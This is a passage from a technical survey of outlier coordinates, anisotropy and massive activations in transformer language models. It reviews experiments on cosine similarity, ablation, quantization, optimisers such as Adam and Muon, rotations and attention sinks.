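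When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates that contributed most, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. This also reversed Ethayarajh's finding that, in GPT-2's last layer, occurrences of the same word seemed hardly more alike than random words. Without the five coordinates, they were clearly more alike. Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is not a global property of the space, which is mostly right for the average cosine in these four models. But 0.25 is still about seven standard deviations above the mean for random directions in 768 dimensions, so a smaller offset may remain in the other coordinates.

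### A large mean and a large variance

A large coordinate can distort cosine similarity in two ways, depending on whether it is constant or varies between vectors. In the earlier example of 1,000 coordinates, the one that always equals 30 raises the average cosine and roughly halves the spread around it. All the differences between pairs still come from the other 999 coordinates, and the pairs stay in roughly the same order of similarity. If the large coordinate instead varies around 0 with variance 900, the average cosine stays near 0, so it doesn't reveal the distortion, but this coordinate produces more than 99% of the variation in cosine between pairs. Whether two vectors count as similar then depends almost entirely on whether they have the same sign in that coordinate.

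To find out which kind of distortion occurs in real models, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate, recomputed the cosine of every pair and correlated the new values with the old. The square of this correlation is the share of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates explain. In BERT's layer 11, the other 767 coordinates explained only 4.6%, so ranking token pairs by similarity there is close to ranking them by the top coordinate's contribution alone. GPT-2's layer 11 is nearer to the harmless case. Its top coordinate supplied over a quarter of the average cosine, but the other coordinates still explained 96.7% of the variation. When the top three were removed, the rest explained 35%.

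Some of the published figures look like copying errors. For RoBERTa and XLNet, the results for cosine and Euclidean distance are identical in every layer. For all four transformers, the results for removing three coordinates and for removing five are the same to three decimals. BERT's results for removing one coordinate do not have this problem.

In XLNet's last layer, the dominant coordinate averages 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the dominant coordinate were 180 for every token, the average cosine similarity would be about 0.99. The measured average was 0.88, so the coordinate must vary a good deal between tokens.

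### Standardising each coordinate

Subtracting the average activation removes a large mean but leaves a large variance. *Standardising* removes both. For each coordinate, it subtracts the mean μᵢ over a sample of text and divides by the standard deviation σᵢ:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

Every coordinate then has mean 0 and variance 1, and none can dominate the cosine by its size alone.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested this on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. They averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences and correlated the cosines between these averages with the ratings. Standardising improved the correlation in every layer except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have very high variance. After standardising, the last layers did about as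 well as the middle layers or better, so they do contain information about word meaning, although earlier work had concluded that they represent it poorly.

These improvements need a control, because reshaping can raise scores even when the vectors contain no information about meaning. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius assigned random vectors to tokens, and after similar processing these vectors nearly matched BERT on sentence similarity tests. Random vectors can do this because similar sentences share words. Timkey and van Schijndel's test uses pairs of different words, which have little such overlap, so the objection to it is weaker.

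Standardising treats each coordinate separately, so it doesn't remove correlations between them. If the variance is concentrated along a direction that spans many coordinates, the vectors can still be spread very unevenly across directions. Standardising also enlarges coordinates that hardly vary, including any that contain only noise. It corrects the similarity measurement without changing the model.

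### Do the models use these coordinates?

Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity dominate the model's predictions. In each of the last four layers, they set one coordinate at a time to zero and compared the model's original probabilities p for the predicted token with the altered probabilities q. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), averaged over 10,000 predictions. It is 0 when p and q are identical and grows as they differ more. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity changed the predictions very little. In BERT's last layer, there was less of a mismatch between the coordinates' influence on cosine similarity and their influence on predictions.

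A coordinate can be very large and still have little effect, because the model multiplies it by learned weights that cosine similarity ignores. At the output, coordinate i adds xᵢwᵢⱼ to the score of token j, where wᵢⱼ is the i-th entry of that token's output vector. If this entry is nearly the same for all tokens, the coordinate shifts every score by nearly the same amount, which barely changes the softmax probabilities.

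Coordinates that dominate cosine similarity can still matter to the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel scaled the contributions to cosine similarity and the influence on the model so that each added up to 1 across the 768 coordinates. On that scale, a coordinate with 99% of the cosine and 1% of the influence still has almost eight times an equal share of the influence. They also report that zeroing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary coordinate.

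Other experiments found that disabling a few coordinates can severely damage a model. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates with unusually large parameters in the layer normalisation that ends each BERT layer. They set the learned scale and constant for these coordinates to zero in all layers at once. BERT-base has two such coordinates, so this changed 48 of about 110 million parameters. The loss on masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, so the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from about 10 to 93. Disabling two random coordinates instead raised the loss only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, disabling two of the outlier coordinates raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

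*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) repeated the BERT experiment with five copies of the model fine-tuned (trained further) on each task. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. The paper also found that the size of the two coordinates correlates with how often a token occurs in the training data. For one coordinate, this correlation peaked in layers 4 to 6, where disabling it also did the most harm. The other correlated with frequency mainly in early layers, but disabling it did more harm in late ones, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

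To test whether frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from scratch. In the first, disabling the most damaging coordinate lowered MNLI accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9%. For the second, they replaced many occurrences of frequent tokens in the training text with rare ones, and disabling the most damaging coordinate lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points. But they acknowledge that the altered text also made the model less accurate before any coordinate was disabled. For the third, they made the end-of-sentence marker about ten times rarer, yet disabling a single coordinate lowered accuracy even more, from 79.2% to 47.4%. They suggest that this model relied more on that coordinate because it was the only outlier.

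*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) found the same pattern at a larger scale. It counted a value as an outlier if its magnitude was at least 6 and it recurred in the same coordinate across many layers and tokens. A model with 6.7 billion parameters had about 150,000 such values in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in six coordinates. Zeroing the outlier coordinates raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, whereas zeroing seven random ones raised it by about 0.1%.

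Dettmers and colleagues came across these coordinates because they wanted to run models with 8-bit whole numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit numbers. The simplest method divides a set of values by the largest absolute value, multiplies by 127, and rounds to whole numbers between −127 and 127. If the largest value is 60, neighbouring levels are 0.47 apart, and everything smaller than 0.24 becomes zero. If the largest is 3, the levels are only 0.024 apart. One rogue dimension can therefore erase much of the information in the others. They solved this by handling the outlier coordinates in 16 bits and the other 99.9% of values in 8. For a model with 13 billion parameters, simple rounding raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, and their method brought it back to 12.45.

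Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, studied what such a coordinate contains after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two possible answers each, then predicted the answer from whether the highest-variance coordinate was above or below a threshold. In GPT-2, this lost 2.85% of the full model's score on average. On film reviews, accuracy was 91.69% with the single coordinate and 91.77% with the full model. The average losses in BERT and RoBERTa were 16% and 19%, which are large because guessing can already get half the answers right.

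This shows that fine-tuning can encode an answer in a rogue dimension, but not that the dimension stores the knowledge needed to work it out. A task with two answers needs only one direction to separate them, and the answer can be read from any coordinate that the direction runs along. In BERT, the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance did far better on one task than the coordinate with the highest, losing only 0.56%.

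### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from where in the model the researchers intervened. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one coordinate at one late layer, so the change could affect only a few later computations. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the same coordinate in every layer. When they disabled it only in BERT's last layer, it did little harm, which is consistent with Timkey and van Schijndel's result. When they disabled it in the last two layers, the loss was 2.67, and the damage grew as they included earlier layers.

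Most of these experiments also set the coordinate to zero, which is a large change if its usual value is far from zero. Zeroing removes the variation that distinguishes one token from another, but it also removes a constant that later layers were trained with. In the example with one coordinate at 30, zeroing it also makes the other 999 coordinates 38% larger after the next RMSNorm. Replacing the coordinate with its average would remove only the variation. Damage from zeroing therefore shows that the model depends on the coordinate, but not that it uses the differences between tokens.

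The effect of disabling outlier coordinates also depends on whether it is done before or after fine-tuning. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both outlier coordinates in an already fine-tuned BERT, its score on a sentence-similarity task fell by 44 points. When they disabled the coordinates before fine-tuning, no task lost more than 2.9 points, so the model could evidently learn to do without them, at least for these tasks.

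Finally, the studies didn't select the same coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel ranked them by their share of cosine similarity, while Kovaleva and colleagues looked at parameters. Puccetti and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier only if disabling it did at least five times the usual damage, so their outliers were important by definition. These results suggest that some large coordinates are essential to the model, but a large share of cosine similarity is poor evidence that a particular coordinate is one of them.

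### Rogue dimensions in newer models

Larger models trained on more data still have these coordinates. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, most of them from 2023 and 2024. They found between 4 and 38 coordinates per model that were extreme for at least half of all inputs. Zeroing them substantially lowered the accuracy of next-word prediction in six models, for example from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen2.5-14B. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, it lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

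In five of the six affected models, the coordinates raise the scores of frequent words. When Pythia-12B predicts "States", they add about 5 to the score of "the", but "States" scores higher because the other coordinates add more to its score. The outlier coordinates seem to act much like a constant, which the rest of the activation has to outweigh when a rarer word fits better. This would also explain how a coordinate can be important to the predictions while containing little information about the text. If they do act this way, replacing them with their averages should do far less harm than zeroing them.

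This conflicts with Puccetti and colleagues' finding that BERT predicts *more* frequent words without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues point to differences in the type of model and in how the coordinates were chosen. The layer probably matters too, since most of their last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers.

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, zeroed each coordinate in turn at every layer after the input in the 2025 model Qwen3-8B. On multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, zeroing the most damaging coordinate for each subject lowered average accuracy from 73.3% to 22.0%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Zeroing the tenth most damaging lowered it by only 4.3 points. Picking the worst of thousands of coordinates separately for each subject, using 50 questions, exaggerates the losses, but chance can hardly explain a drop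 of 51 points. Part of the damage may come from deleting the extreme values that some coordinates take at the first token.

Dominant coordinates still make cosine similarity less reliable in some models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on sentence vectors from 19 models released up to 2024. In nine of the models, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. For these, comparing the *ranks* of the coordinates, which limits the influence of any one of them, improved the correlation with human judgements by an average of 0.053 over cosine. In the other ten, no alternative helped noticeably. Across all 19 models, the gain tended to be larger when the top coordinate held a larger share of the variance (rank correlation 0.86). When Parupudi removed the directions of highest variance, most of cosine's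 disadvantage disappeared. Cosine is usually safe for models trained specifically to produce sentence vectors, because many of them have no dominant coordinate.

Anisotropy can also make comparisons between models unreliable. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, a 2026 study of how 12 models represent emotions, found that the pattern of cosines in the base version of Gemma-3-1B correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with the patterns in the other 11. The paper attributes this to extreme anisotropy, which leaves the differences between cosines so small that noise obscures them. Standardising the activations first would help show whether the model really represents emotions differently.

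Models with the same average cosine can differ greatly in how their variance is distributed. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* reports an average of 0.99 for two models from 2025, Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, and for the older OPT-6.7B. At the layers where languages share most, two principal components hold 98% of the variance in each of the newer models, but it takes 3,477 to hold that much in OPT. The newer models therefore have an offset and very uneven variance, while OPT has a large offset with variance spread widely around it. A principal component can span many coordinates, so these figures don't show how many rogue dimensions the models have.

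### How much room a rogue dimension takes up

A rogue dimension has little direct effect on how many features a model can store in superposition. Suppose a coordinate is so large and variable that no feature can use it. Each feature's reader must then give it almost no weight, which leaves 4,095 of 4,096 dimensions. The earlier formula guarantees about 28,000 directions at a tolerance of 0.1, and losing one dimension lowers that number by a quarter of one percent. Losing 38 coordinates would lower the guaranteed number for a model with 5,120 dimensions by only 9%.

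Rogue dimensions could do more harm when numerical precision is limited. Dettmers and colleagues found that with 8-bit integers and a shared scale, a rogue dimension can wipe out small variations in all the other coordinates. The 16-bit formats in which models usually run avoid this because each coordinate has its own scale. In bfloat16, for example, a coordinate near 2,048 can change only in steps of 16, but the other coordinates keep their full relative precision.

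The low-variance remainder also contains information that can be read out. In the multilingual comparison, simple classifiers trained to recognise a text's language showed that this information lies largely outside the top principal components. In Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, the remaining components account for only the last 2% of the variance.

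## Rotation experiments on why outliers fall on single coordinates

A transformer uses its residual stream in a way that should make all directions equivalent. This makes it hard to explain why activations are large along a single coordinate, though it isn't surprising that they are large along some direction.

### Why no coordinate should be special

Rotating the residual stream changes the numbers in a model's activations but not its predictions, provided the weights are adjusted to match. Let R be a rotation, a matrix that turns vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, and suppose every activation x in the stream becomes Rx. A block multiplies x by a weight matrix W. Replacing W with WRᵀ gives the same result, because Rᵀ undoes R and so WRᵀRx = Wx. Multiplying the block's output matrix by R makes the block add Ru to the stream instead of u, and the stream stays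 rotated because Rx + Ru = R(x + u). Dividing by the root mean square still works, because the root mean square depends only on the vector's length, which R preserves. *ARO* (2026) points out that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share the same R.

Normalisation is a partial exception. LayerNorm's mean subtraction and learned gains for each coordinate both depend on the choice of coordinates. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that a rotation can't be absorbed into the gains. In a trained model, one can avoid this problem by multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix before rotating, but the gains might still single out coordinates during training.

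A space has a *privileged basis* if something in the architecture or the training makes its coordinates different from other directions. Researchers usually describe superposition on the assumption that the residual stream has no privileged basis. In the formula x = Az, rotating all the feature directions together leaves their dot products unchanged, and therefore their interference too. A feature's direction should then be effectively random relative to the coordinates. In 1,280 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 3% of its length (1/√1,280) along any one coordinate, so even a very strong feature should change many coordinates a little.

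### The experiments with rotated models

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for what breaks this symmetry. They used a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates.

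Because the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also used *kurtosis*, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. They treated the coordinates of one activation as a sample of numbers and computed

kurtosis = mean of (xᵢ − x̄)⁴ / [mean of (xᵢ − x̄)²]²,

where x̄ is the mean of the coordinates, then averaged the result over many tokens. If features have random directions, the coordinates of an activation look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. In the earlier example with one coordinate at 30 and 999 random ones, the kurtosis is about 225. The test works in only one direction. A value well above 3 reveals a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out, since features aligned with coordinates could themselves produce normally distributed values.

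The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, so the heavy tails came from alignment with the coordinates. They then tested possible causes of this alignment one by one.

To test whether normalisation causes the outliers, they trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that has one learned scale for all coordinates, so it works identically after any rotation. The model performed as well as the original, and the tails of its activations were as heavy or slightly heavier.

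Elhage and colleagues tested whether a trained model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates, since computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. They randomly rotated the weights of a model with the new normalisation, where rotation should affect the output only through rounding. The loss changed very little, by much less than it differs between two training runs with different random starts.

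Two other models were trained with fixed random rotations built in. In the *shared rotation* model, every block applied the same rotation when reading from the residual stream and its inverse when writing to it. All blocks therefore computed in one set of coordinates, while the stream added up their outputs in another. In the *independent rotations* model, every read and every write had its own rotation. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, so transformers don't need a privileged basis to work well.

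The kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3 in both models. But when Elhage and colleagues measured the shared rotation model's activations just before the MLP, in the coordinates its blocks used, they found tails about as heavy as in the original model. With independent rotations, they found only slightly heavy tails there, mainly in early layers. The outliers therefore appear in the coordinates in which the blocks store their weights, and they become large only if many blocks use the same coordinates. This is strong evidence that rounding in the residual stream does not cause them.

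After ruling out other explanations, Elhage and colleagues considered Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, the main remaining candidate. They called this conclusion provisional because they could have missed some other mechanism.

### How Adam depends on the coordinates

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. Suppose a model has two weights and the first gradient is (1, 0). Adam moves the first weight by η and leaves the second unchanged. Rotating this gradient by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), and Adam then moves both weights by η, a step 1.41 times as long. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, takes equally long steps in both cases.

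*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) traces the difference to the squaring, because squaring each entry of a vector and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating first. Among the common optimisers, SGD, Muon and Shampoo take the same step whether or not the coordinates are rotated, while Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor don't. Singh also trained copies of a transformer that differed only by rotations inside the attention heads and so computed the same function at the start. The copies stayed together under SGD but separated at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training with Adam their attention matrices differed by 56%.

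Adam's dependence on the coordinates doesn't explain why it puts outliers on them. In the two-weight example, Adam takes the longer step along the diagonal, which if anything should favour directions spread over many coordinates. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) propose in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* that limiting the change in each weight, as Adam roughly does, acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of a layer's inputs. Such penalties are known to produce vectors with a few large entries. In small GPT-2 models, inputs were indeed sparser with AdamW (the usual variant of Adam) than with Muon. But they derive only an upper limit on a layer's output, not a penalty in the loss, so the mechanism remains uncertain.

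### Training with SGD or a rotated Adam

The most direct test is to change the optimiser and keep the model the same. *S2D* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison that used a model with 12 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With SGD and momentum, it stayed near 0 throughout. SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is practical only for a very small model.

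*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with GPT-2 models of 130 million parameters and added a new optimiser, OrthoAdam. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. The steps are still adaptive, but they no longer line up with the model's coordinates.

| Optimiser | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
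|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 44 |

The SGD models trained eight times as long as the others, so their perplexities aren't comparable. The comparison of Adam with OrthoAdam is cleaner, and it strongly suggests that the outliers in this model arise because Adam's steps are aligned with the coordinates.

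But OrthoAdam worked only with two changes to the architecture, which all the models in the table share. The first is that the normalisation layers use a single scale instead of a separate gain for each coordinate. With separate gains, training with OrthoAdam gave a kurtosis of 381, higher than the 230 Adam gave in the same architecture. The second is a modified softmax that lets an attention head give little attention to every token. With the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam gave a kurtosis of 323.

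In longer training runs, OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis of a GPT-2 model with the ordinary softmax from 142 to 20 at tokens after the first, but only from 515 to 446 at the first token, where extreme values have a separate cause in the feed-forward blocks. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam made no difference without the modified softmax, and kurtosis stayed at about 170 even at tokens after the first. Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention to the first token and outliers at other tokens are unrelated, but the Llama result doesn't fit that conclusion well.

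In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) got similar results with SOAP, which runs Adam in coordinates computed from the gradients during training. They used a different kurtosis, computed from each coordinate's root mean square over many tokens, which equals 1 if all coordinates are equally large. In a 125-million-parameter model, SOAP lowered this kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and slightly improved perplexity. A smaller learning rate and a larger ε, which makes Adam less adaptive, also reduced outliers. So did using a block without standard normalisation layers, which gave a kurtosis of only 12.0 even with Adam.

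### Muon and the outliers that remain

Muon is the main recent alternative to Adam. It factors the gradient of a weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values, then sets those values to 1 and uses UVᵀ as the update. Rotating the gradient therefore rotates the update in the same way. According to *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025), every disclosed pre-training optimiser among the 28 highest-scoring language models at the time was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon.

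Switching to Muon isn't enough to remove the outliers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained versions of a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each:

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 |
| The same, with an embedding projection | 703 |
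| Muon for the embeddings too | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and single-scale normalisation | 67 |
| The same, with an embedding projection | 0.04 |

The embedding projection consists of two learned matrices, one after the embedding table and one before the output table. They can spread outliers from the embeddings over many coordinates. With both changes, a model trained on a trillion tokens also stayed free of outliers, and training took 2% longer than with Adam. The model still had attention sinks.

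*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that the effects of the optimiser and the architecture must be separated. Park and colleagues' experiment does this only in part, because it has no run with Adam and both architectural changes. However, Elhage and colleagues and Kaul and colleagues trained with Adam and single-scale normalisation and still found heavy tails. Adam, per-coordinate gains and Adam-trained embeddings all seem to contribute to the outliers. The standard recipe for Muon still uses AdamW for the embeddings and the output head, as *MuonQ* (2026) describes. In Park and colleagues' experiment, that recipe lowered excess kurtosis by only 13%, so newer models trained with Muon may still have outlier dimensions.

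In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimisers. They measured the ratio of the largest to the median absolute coordinate in the activations entering the output head. Muon had the lowest ratio, but Shampoo, which also respects rotations, had the highest, so respecting rotations is not sufficient to keep the largest coordinates small. Larger learning rates raised the ratio for every optimiser. These results don't directly contradict those of He and colleagues, who averaged over layers, because they cover only one place in the model.

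Changing the optimiser after pre-training seems to have little effect on outliers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon with Adam in fine-tuning on eight tasks. Kurtosis was slightly lower with Muon on four tasks, slightly lower with Adam on two and about equal on the other two. There is no particular reason to expect an optimiser that treats all directions alike to remove existing outliers.

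### What a rotation leaves unchanged

These experiments explain why outliers fall on single coordinates, but not why so much variance lies along a few directions. A rotation R turns the covariance matrix C into RCRᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues, so the participation ratio, the effective rank and the number of components needed for 90% of the variance don't change. Rotation also preserves the average cosine and all distances between activations. Rotating the example with one coordinate at 30 lowers its kurtosis from about 225 to 3, but its uncentred participation ratio is still 4.4. The large component now contributes a typical magnitude of about 1 to every coordinate instead of 30 to a single one.

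Spreading an outlier across many coordinates makes rounding much less damaging. When Park and colleagues rounded an Adam-trained model to 4 bits, its perplexity was over 14,000 with simple rounding but only 16.6 with QuaRot, which rotates the finished model before rounding it. This improvement doesn't require changing the spectrum.

Coordinate outliers do imply a concentrated spectrum, though the reverse isn't true. He and colleagues' kurtosis depends on the mean squares of the coordinates, which form the diagonal of the uncentred second-moment matrix. The squares of *all* the entries in that matrix add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. It follows that

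uncentred participation ratio ≤ d / kurtosis.

For a layer with 768 coordinates and a kurtosis of 61.4, the participation ratio can be at most 12.5. If the kurtosis falls to 5.1, the limit rises to 151, but the participation ratio may not rise, because correlations between coordinates can keep it low. Something like this seems to happen in practice. He and colleagues found that models trained with rotated optimisers had lower kurtosis but higher correlations between the activations of different inputs. For activations of equal length, the uncentred participation ratio is 1 divided by the mean squared cosine between them, so higher correlations lower it.

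*S2D* goes further and argues that the largest singular values are so extreme mostly because of the optimiser. Its evidence is that SGD, rotations and less adaptive versions of Adam reduce outliers. But a rotation can remove an outlier without changing any singular value, so this evidence doesn't establish the claim.

The optimiser may still affect the spectrum in other ways. In Liu and colleagues' GPT-2 models, the stable rank of the weight matrices (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value) averaged 66 with AdamW and 115 with Muon. These figures describe only the weights, and the spectrum of activations also depends on the text and the other layers. To test whether Adam concentrates the variance as well as aligning it with coordinates, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models to the same loss, one with Adam and one with a rotated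 version of Adam, and compare their activation spectra.

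## Massive activations on the first token

In many models, the concentration of variance that rotation leaves unchanged comes mostly from one token, usually the first in the text.

### Extreme values that hardly vary

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 Meta model. For each sentence, a middle layer produced about 40,000 numbers with a median size of 0.2. At most four were huge, the largest about 2,600. The paper calls such individual vector entries *massive activations* and defines them as having a size above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) uses the same definition.

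In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations always occur in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2 they occur only at the first token, while in some other models they also occur at words such as "and" and "of". The massive activations appear abruptly after one early layer, stay nearly constant through the middle of the network and shrink in the last few layers.

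Massive activations differ from rogue dimensions, which are large at most tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied a version of Dettmers and colleagues' criterion and found 10 outlier coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these coordinates had massive activations.

The values also hardly depend on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they set the values to their averages instead, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. The model's performance therefore depends on the values but not on their variation. Most experiments on rogue dimensions did not include this comparison with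 average values.

### How the first token gets its spike

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the values to one or two early blocks, usually MLPs. In recent models, an MLP computes

y = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h),

where h is the normalised activation, the W's are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Where SiLU changes little, the output is a product of two quantities that are each proportional to h, so doubling h quadruples it.

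For the coordinates with massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, a single input direction accounts for nearly all of this quadratic growth. If s is a vector of length 1 in that direction, coordinate k of the output is approximately

y_k ≈ λ_k (s·h)² = λ_k d cos²θ,

where λ_k is a large constant, d is the number of coordinates and θ is the angle between h and s. (The second form uses the fact that normalisation gives h a length of √d.) All the affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they spike together and in fixed proportions. Most tokens have activations nearly perpendicular to s and get no spike.

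The first token reaches this direction because of its position. A token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token gives all its attention to itself. The attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns its activation towards s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models and found that over 98% produced a spike in first position but rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in early layers, so they can reach the same direction in a similar way.

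The spike then stays in the residual stream, because each block only adds to the stream and the middle blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel the spike by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

Between the layers where the massive activations appear and disappear, normalisation turns the first token's activation into nearly the same vector whatever the token is. In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive values average about 2,557 and −1,507, so the activation has a length of about 2,970. RMSNorm rescales it to length 64, which shrinks the two values to about 55 and −32, and an ordinary coordinate of 0.2 to 0.004. The next block therefore receives two large values and very little else.

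This constant vector gives attention heads a fixed target. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. In many heads, the queries align better with the first token's key than with other keys, so most of the weight goes to the first token. Such a token is called an *attention sink* because it receives much attention regardless of its content. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that sink tokens contribute nearly the same vector to every token that attends to them, so they work like a constant added to the block's output.

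### One layer, one direction or one coordinate

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace the spike in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. They find that the MLP is its main source, but that the preceding normalisation contributes because its learned gains amplify the first token more than the others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues leave the gains out of their formula because they can be multiplied into the next weight matrix, so the two accounts differ partly in where they count the gains. The spike doesn't come from a single layer in every model. Qwen2.5-7B has two early blocks that add massive values, and Pythia-410M also builds them up in stages.

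Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the assumption that SiLU changes its input little. They compared SiLU's inputs and outputs for the first token in six models. The cosine similarity was 0.97 in LLaMA2-7B but 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and only LLaMA2-7B came close to meeting the assumption. They attribute the spike instead to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. They prove that as this coordinate's value x grows large, the output approaches x² times a fixed vector, even though SiLU blocks some of the MLP's units. Both accounts therefore predict quadratic growth, and they are nearly the same if s lies almost along one coordinate.

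In Llama-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 triggers the massive activations. At the first token of one example, its value is 8.8 and all the other coordinates are smaller than 2. When Mao and colleagues fed the MLP random numbers, massive values appeared if the largest number was in coordinate 894, but not if it was in either of two other coordinates.

Another experiment makes it less clear that this coordinate acts alone. Mao and colleagues overwrote its value at the first token and measured the average share of attention that the token received in the next layer. This share was 0.89 in the unaltered model and stayed there for all values above about −2.5. It fell to 0.46 only below −7.5, where the massive activations also disappeared. At the other tokens in the example, the coordinate lay between −0.8 and 1.0, so giving the first token an ordinary value did not remove the attention sink. A large positive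 value therefore does not seem necessary to produce the massive activations.

### Why one long vector makes a text look one-dimensional

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that a single very long activation forces the spectrum of a text to concentrate. Let X be the table with one row per token, x₀ the activation of the first token and xᵢ that of token i. The theorem uses these quantities:

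- M = |x₀|² is the squared length of the first token's activation.
- R = Σ|xᵢ|² is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others.
- α = (1/R) Σ|xᵢ|² cos²θᵢ, where θᵢ is the angle between xᵢ and x₀, is the share of R that lies along the direction of x₀.
- σ₁ is the largest singular value of X, and σ₁² is the largest sum of squares that the tokens have along any single direction.

The theorem is

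σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

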